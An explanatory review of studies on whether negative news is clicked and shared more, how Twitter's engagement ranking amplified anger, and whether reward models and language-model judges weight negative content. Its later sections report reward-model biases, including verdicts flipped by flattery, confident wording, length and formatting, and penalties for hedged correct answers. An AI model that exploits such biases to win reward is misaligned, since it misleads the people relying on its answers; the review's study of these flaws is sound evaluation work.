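The strongest evidence that negative articles are shared more comes from *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (Watson, van der Linden and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected 95,282 articles that *The New York Times*, the *New York Post*, *The Guardian* and the *Daily Mail* published between 2019 and 2021. They counted the Facebook posts and tweets that linked to each article, about 579 million in all.

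Negative articles got an estimated 1.91 times as many shares as positive ones, after adjusting for features such as date and length. The increase was 98% on Facebook and 34% on Twitter (61% with retweets included). On Facebook, it was larger for the two right-leaning papers (122%) than for the two left-leaning ones (70%). Negative articles about sport didn't have a consistent advantage.

These figures are far larger than Upworthy's 2.3%, but they come from comparing articles about different events, whereas Upworthy compared headlines for the same story. Watson and colleagues scored each article by the average tone of the emotional words in its full text. A report of a murder will contain words such as "killed" and "victim" however calmly the journalist writes. Negative articles still got more shares after the researchers adjusted for broad topics, but a single topic such as local news could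 include events as different as a murder and a new bus lane.

Editors may also feature a disaster more prominently than good news, so more people see it and can share it. The adjustments for date, length and topic wouldn't remove that advantage. The study therefore shows that people share more links to negative articles from these newspapers, but not how many shares a newspaper would gain by rewording a story more negatively.

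Watson and colleagues found a pattern that resembles the Upworthy results on out-groups. In seven of the eight combinations of newspaper and social network, negativity went with a larger increase in shares when an article was mainly about the opposing political side. Chance could easily explain the difference in two of the seven. They inferred readers' political side from the newspaper's leaning, so a conservative who shares an article from *The Guardian* would be counted as left-leaning.

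The two studies of social media differ over shares partly because they measured them differently. Watson and colleagues counted all users' posts that linked to an article, while Talaga and colleagues counted how often people shared the outlet's own post. Watson and colleagues also used the logarithm of the count, which reduces the influence of a few very widely shared articles, whereas Talaga and colleagues compared means. The choice of statistic alone can change how large the advantage appears. In the Facebook table, negative non-political posts have a 75% lead in median shares but only an 18% lead in mean shares.

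### A preference for good news about schools

In a Swedish experiment, Andersen and Shehata (2025, *Challenging the Spiral of Negativity*) repeatedly let people choose between news stories that emphasised either positive or negative aspects of the country's schools. People preferred the positive stories, although the researchers had expected them to choose the negative ones more often.

People were also more likely to pick news that matched their existing opinion of the schools, whether negative or positive. A preference for bad news could therefore partly be a preference for news that confirms a negative view. A personalised system would learn to show more bad news to people with negative views and more good news to people with positive views, even if neither group had a negativity bias.

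Reading either kind of story made people's beliefs about schools more positive over time. Andersen and Shehata suggest that the information in the stories mattered more than their framing. So even if a reward favors negative framing, readers won't necessarily view the subject more negatively.

The experiment covers one topic in one country, and people who know they are in a study may choose more respectable news than they would alone on their phones. But the researchers controlled which stories people could choose from, which avoids one problem with the studies of social media.

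### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because people click, like and share for different reasons. They click to find out more, and they may share an article to warn their friends or to mock an opponent. Liking a post about a fatal accident can feel inappropriate, even to someone who read the whole post. Negative news could therefore get more clicks and shares but fewer likes.

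This can't explain why Upworthy's results differ from those of the 398 platforms, since both come from randomised headline tests. The simplest explanation is that Upworthy's readers happened to respond well to negative wording. If the effect varies widely around zero, many sites will show a clear benefit from negative wording, and millions of views at one of them will make its estimate more precise but no more representative of other sites.

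Rarity is unlikely to be the main reason negative wording won clicks at Upworthy. The site called itself a positive news outlet, so negative headlines might have stood out, as a single unpleasant image did in the experiments by Sperlich and Unkelbach. But negative words were almost as common as positive ones in its headlines, making up 2.62% of all words compared with 2.83%.

The period may also matter. Upworthy's click-through rates fell as the site aged, which suggests that readers grew tired of its style, but this overall decline doesn't show that the advantage of negative words shrank. *The Paradox of Negative News* proposes that people pay more attention to negative news at first and may start to avoid it as they see more. A headline test would miss this later avoidance because it counts clicks only from people who still visit the site. The studies of different periods also cover different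 outlets, so they can't separate the effect of time from that of the audience.

The definition of negativity varies across studies even more than the outcome does. Robertson and colleagues counted words in headlines, Watson and colleagues scored whole articles, and Talaga and colleagues included bad events that a journalist had described neutrally. A headline such as "Two die in house fire" is negative by the last definition, and no accurate rewording would make it positive.

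For a model that writes headlines, the randomised tests are the most relevant evidence, and they don't support a general bonus for negative wording across news sites. A feed chooses between different stories, so the differences in sharing that Watson and colleagues measured could affect its predictions even if they come entirely from the subject matter. Neither set of results supports using the same negativity bonus for every outlet and every type of response.

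### Testing the average effect

To measure the average effect of wording, researchers would have to run the same experiment at many news sites. For each story, writers would produce a negative headline and a neutral one with the same facts, length and level of detail. Independent raters would check that the two were equally clear and revealed the same amount about the story. A third, positive headline would show whether readers are drawn to negativity or put off by cheerfulness.

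Each site would assign headlines to individual visitors at random and keep the proportions fixed throughout. Many commercial tests don't do this. Chartbeat's system, for example, sends more readers to the leading headline while a test is still running, so the winner and loser may end up with different audiences. Fixed proportions would avoid that problem, and checking the number of views would reveal a fault like the one at Upworthy.

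At a click-through rate of 1.39%, the experiment would need about 2.8 million views of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2% relative difference. More views at the same site wouldn't show whether the result holds elsewhere. If the true effect at each site typically differed from the average by five percentage points, researchers would need about 50 randomly chosen sites to detect an average effect of 2%, even if they measured each site perfectly.

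Researchers would also have to decide in advance whether to weight sites equally, to see what happens at a typical site, or by views, to see what happens to a typical reader. The two averages can differ a lot. In the Chartbeat data, the median site had run 19 tests and a couple of sites had run tens of thousands, so a simple average over tests would mostly describe those few sites.

If the 95% confidence interval for the average lay entirely within half a percent of zero, a bonus like Upworthy's would clearly not be typical. An average near 2% would mean the earlier null result probably came from how researchers measured tone or from uncontrolled differences between headlines. Either way, the spread between sites would show how far a developer could go wrong by training a reward on one site's clicks and using it at another.

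The sites could also record shares and return visits by the same people, to show whether people share what they click and whether a headline that gains clicks loses readers later. Some stories should concern dangers that readers can act on, such as a heater recall, with one headline mentioning the fire risk and the other the refund. If the fire headline got more clicks only among people who own the heater, the extra clicks would reflect the usefulness of the warning rather than a general taste for alarm.

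## Whether ranking by engagement shows people more negativity than they want

*Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* found that negative wording had no average effect on headline clicks, but a feed chooses between different posts rather than versions of one headline. An audit found that Twitter's ranking showed people angrier tweets than a chronological feed did, and that people were less likely to want the political tweets the ranking chose. However, some people may have been rejecting the other side's politics rather than the anger.

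A feed may be full of anger because its users chose to follow angry people or because they like angry posts, and in either case the ranking would reflect their taste accurately. To test whether ranking shows people more anger than they want, researchers have to compare the ranked feed with an unranked one from the accounts people follow, and ask people which posts they want.

### How the audit compared two timelines

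Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did both in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that hid the page while collecting the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from each person's chronological timeline. On average, between two and three tweets appeared in both sets. Some people took part up to four times, which produced 1,730 pairs of timelines.

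Participants judged all the tweets in random order. They rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy each tweet's author seemed, and how strongly the tweet made them feel each emotion, from "not at all" (0) to "extremely" (4). For tweets about political or social issues, they also reported which side the tweet favored, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it made them think better or worse of people on the left and right. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, answering yes, indifferent or no.

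### The effect on emotions and hostility

The table shows how far the ranked timeline differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations:

| Emotion | Authors, all tweets | Readers, all tweets | Authors, political tweets | Readers, political tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Sadness | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Anxiety | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
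| Happiness | 0.02 | 0.12 | −0.06 | −0.02 |

Chance could easily explain the values from −0.06 to 0.02. The others are clear effects, but the units make them look larger than they are. A standard deviation here measures how much people's average ratings differed, and those averages vary much less than ratings of individual tweets. The increase of 0.47 standard deviations in authors' anger is a rise from 0.35 to 0.55 on the scale from 0 to 4. The share of tweets expressing any anger rose from 18% to 26%, and from 52% to 62% among political tweets.

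Authors' happiness barely changed, so the ranking favored negative emotions rather than emotion in general. Readers, however, felt happier, angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier but less angry, sad and anxious, because companies test their rankings partly to see whether users come back.

Among political tweets, the share hostile to the other side rose from 37% to 44%. Readers' views of their political opponents worsened by 0.17 standard deviations, and their views of their own side improved slightly, by 0.08. The researchers also had the language model GPT-4 rate each tweet author's emotions and hostility, and its ratings showed the same pattern.

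The chronological timeline favors accounts that post often, so it isn't a neutral standard. News organizations filled much of it. Reuters appeared 532 times there and 14 times in the ranked timelines. Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared 151 times in the chronological timelines and 1,387 times in the ranked ones, where he accounted for about one tweet in twelve. The news site Platformer alleged at the time that Twitter was artificially boosting Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. Some of the extra anger in the ranked timelines may have come from replacing news reports with commentary, and some of the ranking may not have depended on predicted engagement.

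### Which tweets people wanted

| | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets: wanted | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| All tweets: unwanted | 13.4% | 13.3% |
| Political tweets: wanted | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Political tweets: unwanted | 16.2% | 22.0% |

In the audit, people liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall, but the ranking made the political part of the feed worse by their own standards. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranking than without it. For political tweets, then, engagement seems to be a skewed measure of what people say they want.

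The increase in angry tweets can't fully explain why a larger share of the political tweets was unwanted. Even if every unwanted political tweet in the chronological timeline had been angry, only 31% of the angry tweets would have been unwanted. At that rate, a rise of ten percentage points in angry tweets would add about three points of unwanted ones, but the actual increase was nearly six. Stronger anger may explain some of the difference, since the share of political tweets that seemed extremely angry rose from 6.6% to 10.3%.

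Another likely reason is that the ranking showed many people more tweets from the other side. About three-quarters of the participants leaned left, and for them the share of political tweets that leaned right rose from 8% to 16%. If they rejected 60% of those tweets and 10% of the others, this change alone would raise the share of unwanted tweets by nearly four percentage points. For right-leaning participants, the share of left-leaning tweets was about 21% in both timelines.

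### A timeline built from stated preferences

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranks tweets by whether each person said they wanted them. They gave a tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets from the two timelines combined, breaking ties at random. A typical person had about 18 different tweets and wanted about 11 of them, so the new timeline was often a random selection of wanted tweets, with no way to put the person's favorites first.

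This timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than Twitter's, and readers' own emotions changed in the same way. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents. It was less hostile because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Readers' opinions of the two sides didn't clearly improve compared with Twitter's ranking.

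Ranking by stated preferences could therefore make a feed more pleasant and more one-sided. The researchers tried to avoid this by breaking ties in favor of tweets without hostility toward the other side. This rule greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. It could have a large effect because so many tweets had the same score.

The simulation could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter's ranking had selected. People might welcome civil posts from their opponents, but those tweets may have included few such posts. The simulation also used people's actual answers, whereas a real feed would have to predict them for posts nobody has rated, and its prediction mistakes would probably make the benefits smaller.

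### Whether people's stated preferences are honest

People in the audit may have said they disliked angry posts to look thoughtful, while their clicks showed what they enjoy. Their answers don't entirely fit this explanation, because people trying to seem fair-minded would probably have rejected attacks on their opponents. Such attacks were about as common in the timeline built from their stated preferences as in the one ranked by engagement.

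To reduce self-flattering answers, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 young Americans to choose posts for an invented person in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. Their feeds had more reliable sources than a feed designed for engagement. But the researchers had picked participants whose behaviour already differed from their stated preferences, and they measured the reliability of sources, not negativity.

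In a much larger experiment, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (*News Customization with AI*, 2025) gave 3,478 Americans a news app that used AI to rewrite Associated Press articles, and recorded what they read. Some users could choose a style for their news, such as "More Positive", "More Negative" or "Entertaining", and change it at any time. Others received a single unlabeled style throughout and didn't know that other styles existed.

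Users who could choose between versions spent only 2% of their time in "More Negative" while the researchers were paying them to use the app daily, and 1% after the payments stopped. When "Facts Only" was an option, they spent 46% of their time there during the paid period. So they avoided extra negativity in their reading as well as in surveys. But the label "More Negative" may have put some people off, and the negative versions only made the wording more alarming, so users who avoided them still read about the same bad events.

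The users who couldn't choose are more informative about engagement signals. After the payments ended, people with the negative version spent about as much time reading as people with the regular version, but they were less satisfied with their news. They had little reason to give a flattering answer, since they didn't know their version was negative. People with the unlabelled positive version were also less satisfied, which suggests that readers dislike an obvious slant in either direction.

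A reward based on reading time would have given the negative and regular versions similar scores. So a reward signal can serve readers poorly without favoring negativity, because it doesn't measure their dissatisfaction.

### How a feed can exaggerate individual tastes

Noh and Soroka found lasting differences in SmartNews users' taste for negative news and examined how far the app's personalised feeds sustained them. The feeds matter because people can only choose from the stories they are shown, and a feed may use those choices to select what to show next.

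Suppose a reader is 1.5 times as likely to click on a negative story as on any other. If half the stories in the feed are negative, they will get 60% of the reader's clicks. If each new feed matches the previous round's share of clicks, negative stories will get 69% of the clicks in the second round and 88% in the fifth. The share grows even though the reader's preference stays the same, because earlier clicks have already made each new feed more negative.

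Researchers can therefore learn little about people's preferences from the share of clicks that go to negative stories unless they also know how many negative stories people saw. A feed could avoid this loop by predicting the chance of a click for each story shown instead of copying the mix of past clicks. Even then, ranking puts the highest predictions first, so someone who clicks on 6% of negative stories and 4% of others could get a feed made up almost entirely of negative ones, though such a modest preference doesn't mean they want only negative stories.

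### Attention that fades

*The Paradox of Negative News* tracked people's behaviour as they used a social media feed containing real news. Negative stories drew more engagement at first, but their lead faded within seconds. Engagement with positive news also declined, but less.

A ranking that mainly rewards the first reaction would capture the early advantage but miss how it fades. A total over several minutes would include both but hide the change by combining them into one number. Neither measure would show whether someone is less likely to open the app the next day.

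Suppose a grim feed gets 10 clicks per visit and 20 visits a month, while a calmer one gets 9 clicks per visit and 25 visits a month. The grim feed gets 11% more clicks per visit, but the calmer one gets more clicks over the month, 225 to 200. A company that tested the feeds for only a few days could choose the grim one, even though it is worse for the company's own business.

The experiment found a change within seconds, so it doesn't prove that negative feeds drive people away over weeks. Research described in PsyPost's *How partisans change their news habits when the headlines look bad* comes closer to showing this. It found that when coverage was negative, people sometimes avoided hard news, ended a reading session early or switched to outlets that shared their politics. In Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling?*, the researcher William Brady predicted that a focus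 on short-term engagement would start to bring social media companies diminishing returns.

### Negativity that doesn't come from ranking

Online conversation can become more negative even without a ranking that favors negativity. In *Differentiation drives the erosion of positivity on social media*, Mao, Leong and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.05 billion comments from 2,150 Reddit communities and found that comments became more negative as threads continued and as communities aged.

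The researchers think this happens because people want to say something new, and there are more ways to be negative than positive. In Harvard Gazette's *Does vitriol make you feel special?* (2026), co-author Joshua Jackson gave the example of a film discussion where the top comment is "I liked it". Someone who wants to add something different may have to mention a fault. This fits Rozin and Royzman's observation that people have a more varied vocabulary for bad things than for good ones.

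Several patterns support this account. Negative comments differed more in meaning from what others had already said, and larger communities, where more people compete to be original, became more negative. The shift was also strongest in conversations that began positively, but this is weaker evidence because unusually cheerful conversations tend to become more ordinary whatever people's motives. Reddit also uses votes to order posts and comments, so the comments alone can't rule out an effect of ranking.

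In an experiment with 3,685 people, participants in simulated online conversations became more negative over time only if the researchers rewarded them for being unique, even though nobody rewarded negativity. This drift may have limits. The main analysis covered only the first 50 comments in each thread, and Jackson said that in rare threads with thousands of comments, people could stand out by being positive again.

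People also spread negative posts themselves. According to *Negative expressions are shared more on Twitter for public figures*, most original posts on social media are positive, but people share negative ones more, so what users see is more negative than what people write. Sharing affects chronological feeds too. In the Twitter audit, 31% of the tweets in readers' chronological timelines came from accounts they didn't follow, probably in large part because people they did follow had shared them.

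These other causes affect both timelines, so they don't explain the difference the audit found between them. Because of them, though, switching off the ranking would still leave a good deal of negativity in place. The ranking may also have a longer-term effect that the audit missed. If angry posts get more attention, people may learn to write more of them, which would put more angry posts in the chronological timeline too. The difference between the two timelines would then understate the effect of the ranking.

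### Testing what people want

Researchers could separate a dislike of anger from a dislike of opponents by showing people calm and angry posts from both sides about the same events. If people wanted their own side's angry posts as much as its calm ones, but rejected both kinds from opponents, they would be objecting to opponents rather than to anger. If they preferred calm posts from both sides, a ranking that favored angry posts would be showing them more negativity than they want.

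To check whether participants give answers that make themselves look good, the researchers could tell a random half that their answers will determine their real feed for the next month, and then keep that promise. People in that half who enjoy angry posts would have a reason to admit it. If both halves gave the same answers, the objection that stated preferences are mostly self-flattery would be much weaker.

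A platform could randomly give users either its usual feed or a calmer one, and let them switch with a single tap. If most people in both groups ended up with the calmer feed, that would be strong evidence that they prefer it. If most kept the feed they started with, their choices would mainly reflect inertia. The test should run for months and record return visits as well as clicks. An experiment described by Northwestern University (2026) already compared rankings over two months with weekly surveys, but letting people switch would also show which feed they choose once they know both.

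## Whether reward models give negative content more weight

Audits of reward models haven't found a general bonus for negative content. In the largest audit of single words, scores varied more among positive words when the question called for something good, and more, on average, among negative words when it called for something bad. In tests with full answers, a cheerful tone tended to raise the score. But none of these tests included human votes on the same answers, so they can't show whether a model's leaning came from human votes.

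### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Christian and colleagues had ten openly available reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a unit of text such as a word, part of a word, an emoji or a scrap of computer code. Reward models built on Google's Gemma have vocabularies of about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000. Nine of the ten models were among the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard, and the tenth was the best model with two billion parameters.

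The smallest Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to forms of "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to violent words, profanities and slurs. A Llama-based model from the same developer ranked "freedom" highest and mostly code fragments lowest. In all ten models, most tokens scored low, and a few scored far above the rest.

The researchers used two dictionaries that psychologists also use to see how the scores varied with valence. One labels words as positive or negative, and the other gives each word a value from −5 to 5. They fitted one line to the positive words and another to the negative words. The slope of each line is the change in score for each extra point of valence. If the slope were 0.5 for positive words and 0.2 for negative ones, a two-point increase in valence would raise the score by 1.0 among positive words but by only 0.4 among negative words.

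| Question | Words with the steeper slope, on average | Models showing this |
|---|---|---|
| "Greatest thing ever" | Positive | 8 of 10 |
| "Best thing ever" | Positive | 9 of 10 |
| "Worst thing ever" | Negative | 5 of 10 |

For "worst", negative words scored higher than positive ones, as they should. The average slope was also steeper among the negative words, but half the models didn't show this. Even eight out of ten models is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they came from only five developers and two base model families, so they aren't independent tests.

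### Why the slopes don't show a negativity bias

Reward models' scores were more sensitive to differences among positive words when the question asked for the greatest thing, and to differences among negative words when it asked for the worst. A simple negativity bias would have made differences among negative words matter more for both questions. The pattern probably arises because a reward model scores how well a word answers the question. "Murder" and "rain" are both wrong answers to "What is the greatest thing ever?", so there is little reason to score them differently, while "love" is a strong answer and "lunch" a weak one. When the question asks for the worst thing, the negative words are the serious candidates.

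Christian and colleagues compare this with how people respond to framing. In the research they cite, people chose between an exciting holiday with many attractions and many drawbacks and a plainer one with few of either. People tended to pick the exciting holiday both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel, because the first question drew their attention to the attractions and the second to the drawbacks. Christian and colleagues suspect that reward models learn too little about differences between bad answers because developers normally ask voters which answer is better.

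We also can't tell from a steep slope whether negative content earns more reward. A steeper slope among negative words would mean larger penalties for the most negative ones when the question is about the greatest thing, but larger bonuses when it is about the worst thing. The slopes also don't meet the standard of equal strength, because a word valued at +3 in the dictionaries may not be as strong as one valued at −3.

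Results for longer answers hinted that negativity was penalized. The researchers searched for answers that the smallest Gemma-based model scored very high or very low, using an algorithm that swaps tokens one by one. Answers that called the question subjective scored well for both "best" and "worst", and especially for "worst". The researchers thought this might reflect a general avoidance of negative sentiment, even where the question calls for it. The highest-scoring three-token answer to "greatest" scored 9.4, while the highest-scoring one to "worst", which contained the word "regret", scored only 4.6.

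Those two numbers aren't directly comparable, though, because they come from different prompts. A safer comparison is the gap between the highest and lowest scores for each question, which was 22.0 for "greatest" and 17.1 for "worst". The smaller gap for "worst" is still consistent with the model tending not to reward apt negative answers highly, but this is only one model, and the search may have missed the true extremes.

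In most of the models, words that are more common in English also got higher scores. Positive words tend to be more common, so some of their advantage may come from familiarity rather than valence. After the researchers adjusted for valence, common words still had a clear advantage in eight models for "worst", in five for "greatest" and in two for "best".

### Comparison with human rankings

Christian and colleagues compared the models with people using data from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two things from Wikipedia, such as sliced bread and a bike lane, and asks which they rank higher. The data covered about 1.8 million choices by 12,515 users among more than 7,000 items. The researchers had each reward model score the same items as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept.

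Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings. It is 1 if they put every pair of items in the same order, 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average τ between people and models was 0.29, which means they put about 65% of pairs in the same order. Two reward models agreed with each other more, with a τ of 0.55, or about 78% of pairs.

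Agreement between the models and people was 0.19 among the 100 items that people ranked highest and 0.08 among the 100 they ranked lowest. This means the models ordered about 60% of pairs as people did at the top and 54% at the bottom, which is hardly better than chance. People ranked the Holocaust last, but most models ranked it considerably higher. The models separated bad things poorly, whereas a reward with a strong negativity bias might be expected to separate them especially well.

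The difference between 0.19 and 0.08 is only suggestive. With 100 items, chance typically moves a single model's τ by about 0.07, and averaging over similar models removes only part of that noise. Some items had thousands of human comparisons and others as few as six, so parts of the human ranking are unreliable. The question was also about the greatest thing, so every item at the bottom is a wrong answer. Repeating the comparison with a question about the worst thing would show whether the models are poor at distinguishing between bad things or only between wrong answers.

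Some of the largest disagreements concerned groups of people. The website's users ranked "Black people" around 203rd, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. "Homosexuals" was among the lowest-scoring words for one Llama-based model. In the search for longer answers, "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both "greatest" and "worst".

If the reward model treated a group as bad, the group's name should score well as an answer to "worst". A low score on both questions suggests that the word itself lowers the reward. Christian and colleagues tentatively trace this to harmlessness training, in which raters rightly reject hateful answers. Names of minorities probably appear more often in the rejected answers than in the preferred ones, so the reward model learns to penalise the names as well as the hatred, even in harmless text. Nobody has confirmed this by changing the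 training data, and few developers document their data well enough for outsiders to check.

One-word answers leave out most of what matters in a chatbot's reply. "Murder" is grim in any tone, so a test that uses single words can't separate tone from content. It also can't detect negativity dominance, which appears only when an answer combines good and bad points. Raters rarely choose between one-word answers to questions like these, so many of the scores are extrapolations to text unlike anything in the training data.

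### Leanings that come from the base model

Developers build a reward model by training an existing language model further on votes, so some of its biases may come from the original model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the same ten reward models again in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using 54 questions, half about good things and half about bad ones. They compared how the models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "ability", and words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked achievement words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked relationship words higher. On the negative questions, both differences reversed.

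The same difference appeared in the underlying language models before any training on votes. To see how long it lasts, the team trained its own reward models from one Llama and one Gemma model, using the same votes and settings for both. With about 77,000 votes, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. In a separate set of runs, the two came close together only after roughly 100,000 votes. In an exploratory test with reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen models, a gap remained even after 100,000 votes.

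This study measured achievement and relationships, not good and bad, so it doesn't show that reward models inherit a negativity bias. But it suggests that if a reward model scores grim answers higher or lower, the cause may be the text its base model learned from, and the people who voted may have no such preference. Any claim that the model inherited the preference from voters needs evidence that their votes lean the same way as its scores.

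Human votes may lean only slightly against a negative tone. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that joy was the most common tone among both the chosen and the rejected answers in a set of human preference data. The chosen answers were slightly more often joyful or loving and the rejected ones slightly more often angry, but the difference in overall sentiment was minimal. The comparison didn't hold the content of the answers fixed, so even that small difference may have come from something other than tone.

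### Tests of tone in full answers

Researchers usually expect a bias toward pleasant content. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of language models that grade other models' answers, defines sentiment bias as favoring cheerful or neutral answers over negative or fearful ones. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tested such judges by adding different emotions to good and bad answers.

To test reward models, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, had the language model GPT-4o rewrite texts to change only their sentiment. But GPT-4o also makes other changes, such as correcting typos. In a check on the method, they had it rewrite a film review full of typos so that it no longer began with a vowel. The original scored −7.6 and the rewrite −5.6. The score rose because GPT-4o had corrected the typos, but a simple comparison would attribute the two-point difference to the opening vowel.

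Their solution was to rewrite the text a second time, restoring the original attribute, and to compare the two rewrites:

effect of positive sentiment = average of (reward of the positive rewrite − reward of the negative rewrite)

Both texts now have their typos corrected, so the correction cancels out. In the example, the second rewrite began with a vowel again and also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero, which is correct. The method assumes that GPT-4o's unwanted changes are equally likely in either direction and add the same amount to the reward regardless of sentiment.

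With this method, Reber and colleagues found larger effects of sentiment than a plain comparison of positive and negative texts had suggested. They print one reward model's scores for positive and negative rewrites of ten sample chatbot answers. The positive rewrite scored higher for eight answers, the negative rewrite scored higher for one, and the two tied for one.

However, the rewrites often changed the facts as well as the tone. The largest gap among the ten came from an answer about a university degree. The positive version listed things a graduate is able to do, and the negative version listed them as things the graduate is *unable* to do. In another pair, potatoes and tomatoes went from "popular choices" to "unpopular choices". A reward model that scored only accuracy would also give these negative versions lower scores. Some other negative rewrites were odd, such as a question about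 folding clothes so that they are "frustratingly square". Because such phrasing appears mainly in the negative versions, its effect on the scores doesn't cancel out and can look like a penalty for negativity.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, kept the quality of the answers under closer control. They started with pairs in which people had preferred one answer. A language model then made the better answer less emotional and the worse one more so, as in a wrong sum announced as "wonderful and exciting". Another model discarded pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better. The researchers then counted how many of a reward model's originally correct verdicts became wrong. They did the same for other superficial features:

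| Feature added to the worse answer | Correct verdicts that became wrong, range across seven reward models |
|---|---|
| Emotional tone | 4.7% to 14.9% |
| Flattery or agreement | 10.5% to 20.5% |
| Confident wording | 6.3% to 28.1% |
| Extra length | 12.5% to 38.2% |
| Attractive formatting | 20.4% to 50.2% |

Tone had one of the weakest effects. Even the low figures may overstate it, because any rewriting flips some close verdicts by accident. For one of the most robust models, 288 verdicts went from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right across all applicable features, a difference that could be due to chance. Two people checked a sample of the pairs and agreed that the rewriting had preserved the order of quality in all 12 pairs about tone, but they didn't vote on the pairs as ordinary raters would. The test also always made the worse answer emotional, so it can't show how a reward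 model scores a correct answer in a gloomy or alarming tone.

*DynaCF* (2026) similarly scores versions of a preferred answer that keep the content but neutralise surface features such as tone, formatting and length. It measures how much the reward changes but not in which direction, so a model that rewards cheerfulness and one that rewards gloom could look equally sensitive.

Another audit is relevant to warnings, although it didn't test emotional tone. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models correct and incorrect answers to factual and mathematical questions. When the correct answer opened with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. Honest warnings often need hedging because most dangers are unlikely. If this penalty carries over to medical advice, it could increase both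 false reassurance and false alarm. A reward model could score "this mole is harmless" above "this mole is probably harmless, but see a doctor if it changes", or score a flat statement that the mole is cancer above a cautious one that it might be.

### Language models that rate gains and losses

Two recent studies of valence tested language models, not reward models. They are relevant because developers build reward models from language models, and many now use language models instead of people to judge answers.

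In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) gave language models a task used by Charpentier and colleagues, who had found that people rated gains and equal losses about equally strongly. The models rated how winning or losing different amounts of money would feel, on a scale from −50 to 50. Eight of nine post-trained models (those trained further to act as assistants) rated gains more strongly than losses. Gemini 3 Flash was the most extreme, with ratings that averaged about 50 for gains of £6 or more but only about −26 for losses of the same size. The ninth model rated losses more strongly than gains for amounts below about £2, and gains more strongly for larger amounts.

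When two of the models rated all the outcomes in a single prompt, the extra weight on gains disappeared in one and became a slight extra weight on losses in the other. The extra weight on gains also largely disappeared when models chose between a gamble and a certain amount. Across the nine models, the loss-aversion coefficient λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with the average of 1.96 for people in the analysis by Brown and colleagues.

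One language model without any assistant training also rated gains more strongly, at about 41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it. Marks and Vollberg treat this result as preliminary. If it holds for other models, some reward models may lean toward the positive before they are trained on any votes. But saying how winning money would feel is very different from judging an answer's quality, and the ratings aren't evidence that the models feel anything. The effect of the prompt also matters for audits, because a reward model learns from pairs but scores one answer at a time. Researchers shouldn't assume that a language model's ratings of single outcomes, or its choices between them, predict what a reward model built from it will do.

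### Language models that judge after a run of rejections

Negative verdicts can also influence later ones. To save money, some developers have a language model judge many items in one long conversation. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a model's earlier verdicts affect its next one. Twelve models judged whether computer code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. They judged each item either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts that were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split.

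The earlier verdicts shifted the next one in the same direction, by about five percentage points on average. A mostly negative history shifted the verdict on the same item 1.52 times as much as a mostly positive one. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty. Verdicts on items the model was already uncertain about shifted about twice as much as the others.

This resembles the effect of harsh emails on how people judged the next email, but a simpler possible cause is that the models tend to answer "no". Even a history with equal numbers of each verdict pushed them toward "no", and other researchers have found the same tendency when language models answer yes-or-no questions. Temkit couldn't separate this tendency from extra weight on negative verdicts. About 7% of the responses were also too unclear to count as "yes" or "no", and under the least favourable assumption about them, the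 overall effect would almost vanish.

The asymmetry concerns disapproval rather than grim content, so a judge in this state would reject a cheerful answer as readily as a gloomy one. If a developer trained a reward model on its verdicts, the error would depend on the order of the items, and randomizing the order would spread it evenly over both kinds of answer. The error would become a bias against negative content only if such answers tended to follow rejections, for instance because the developer had grouped all the medical questions together. Starting a new conversation for each item removes the problem.

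### A matched-pair audit

To find out whether reward models give negative content more weight than people do, researchers would need pairs of answers with the same content and accuracy that differ only in tone or threat. People and reward models would then judge the same pairs.

To test tone, writers would produce a calm and an alarming version of each answer. To test threat, they would keep the wording calm and present the same fact as a danger in one version and a benefit in the other, as Fessler and colleagues did with the hiking trail. The two sets need to stay separate because a reward model could penalise alarming language and still reward calm warnings. Experts would check the accuracy of every version, and the writers would match length, hedging and word frequency, since all three can also affect the reward.

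The audit should include some questions that call for bad news, such as what could go wrong with an operation, and some that don't. Otherwise auditors could mistake a high score for an answer that fits the question for a sign of bias. It is easy to misread the one-word results in the same way.

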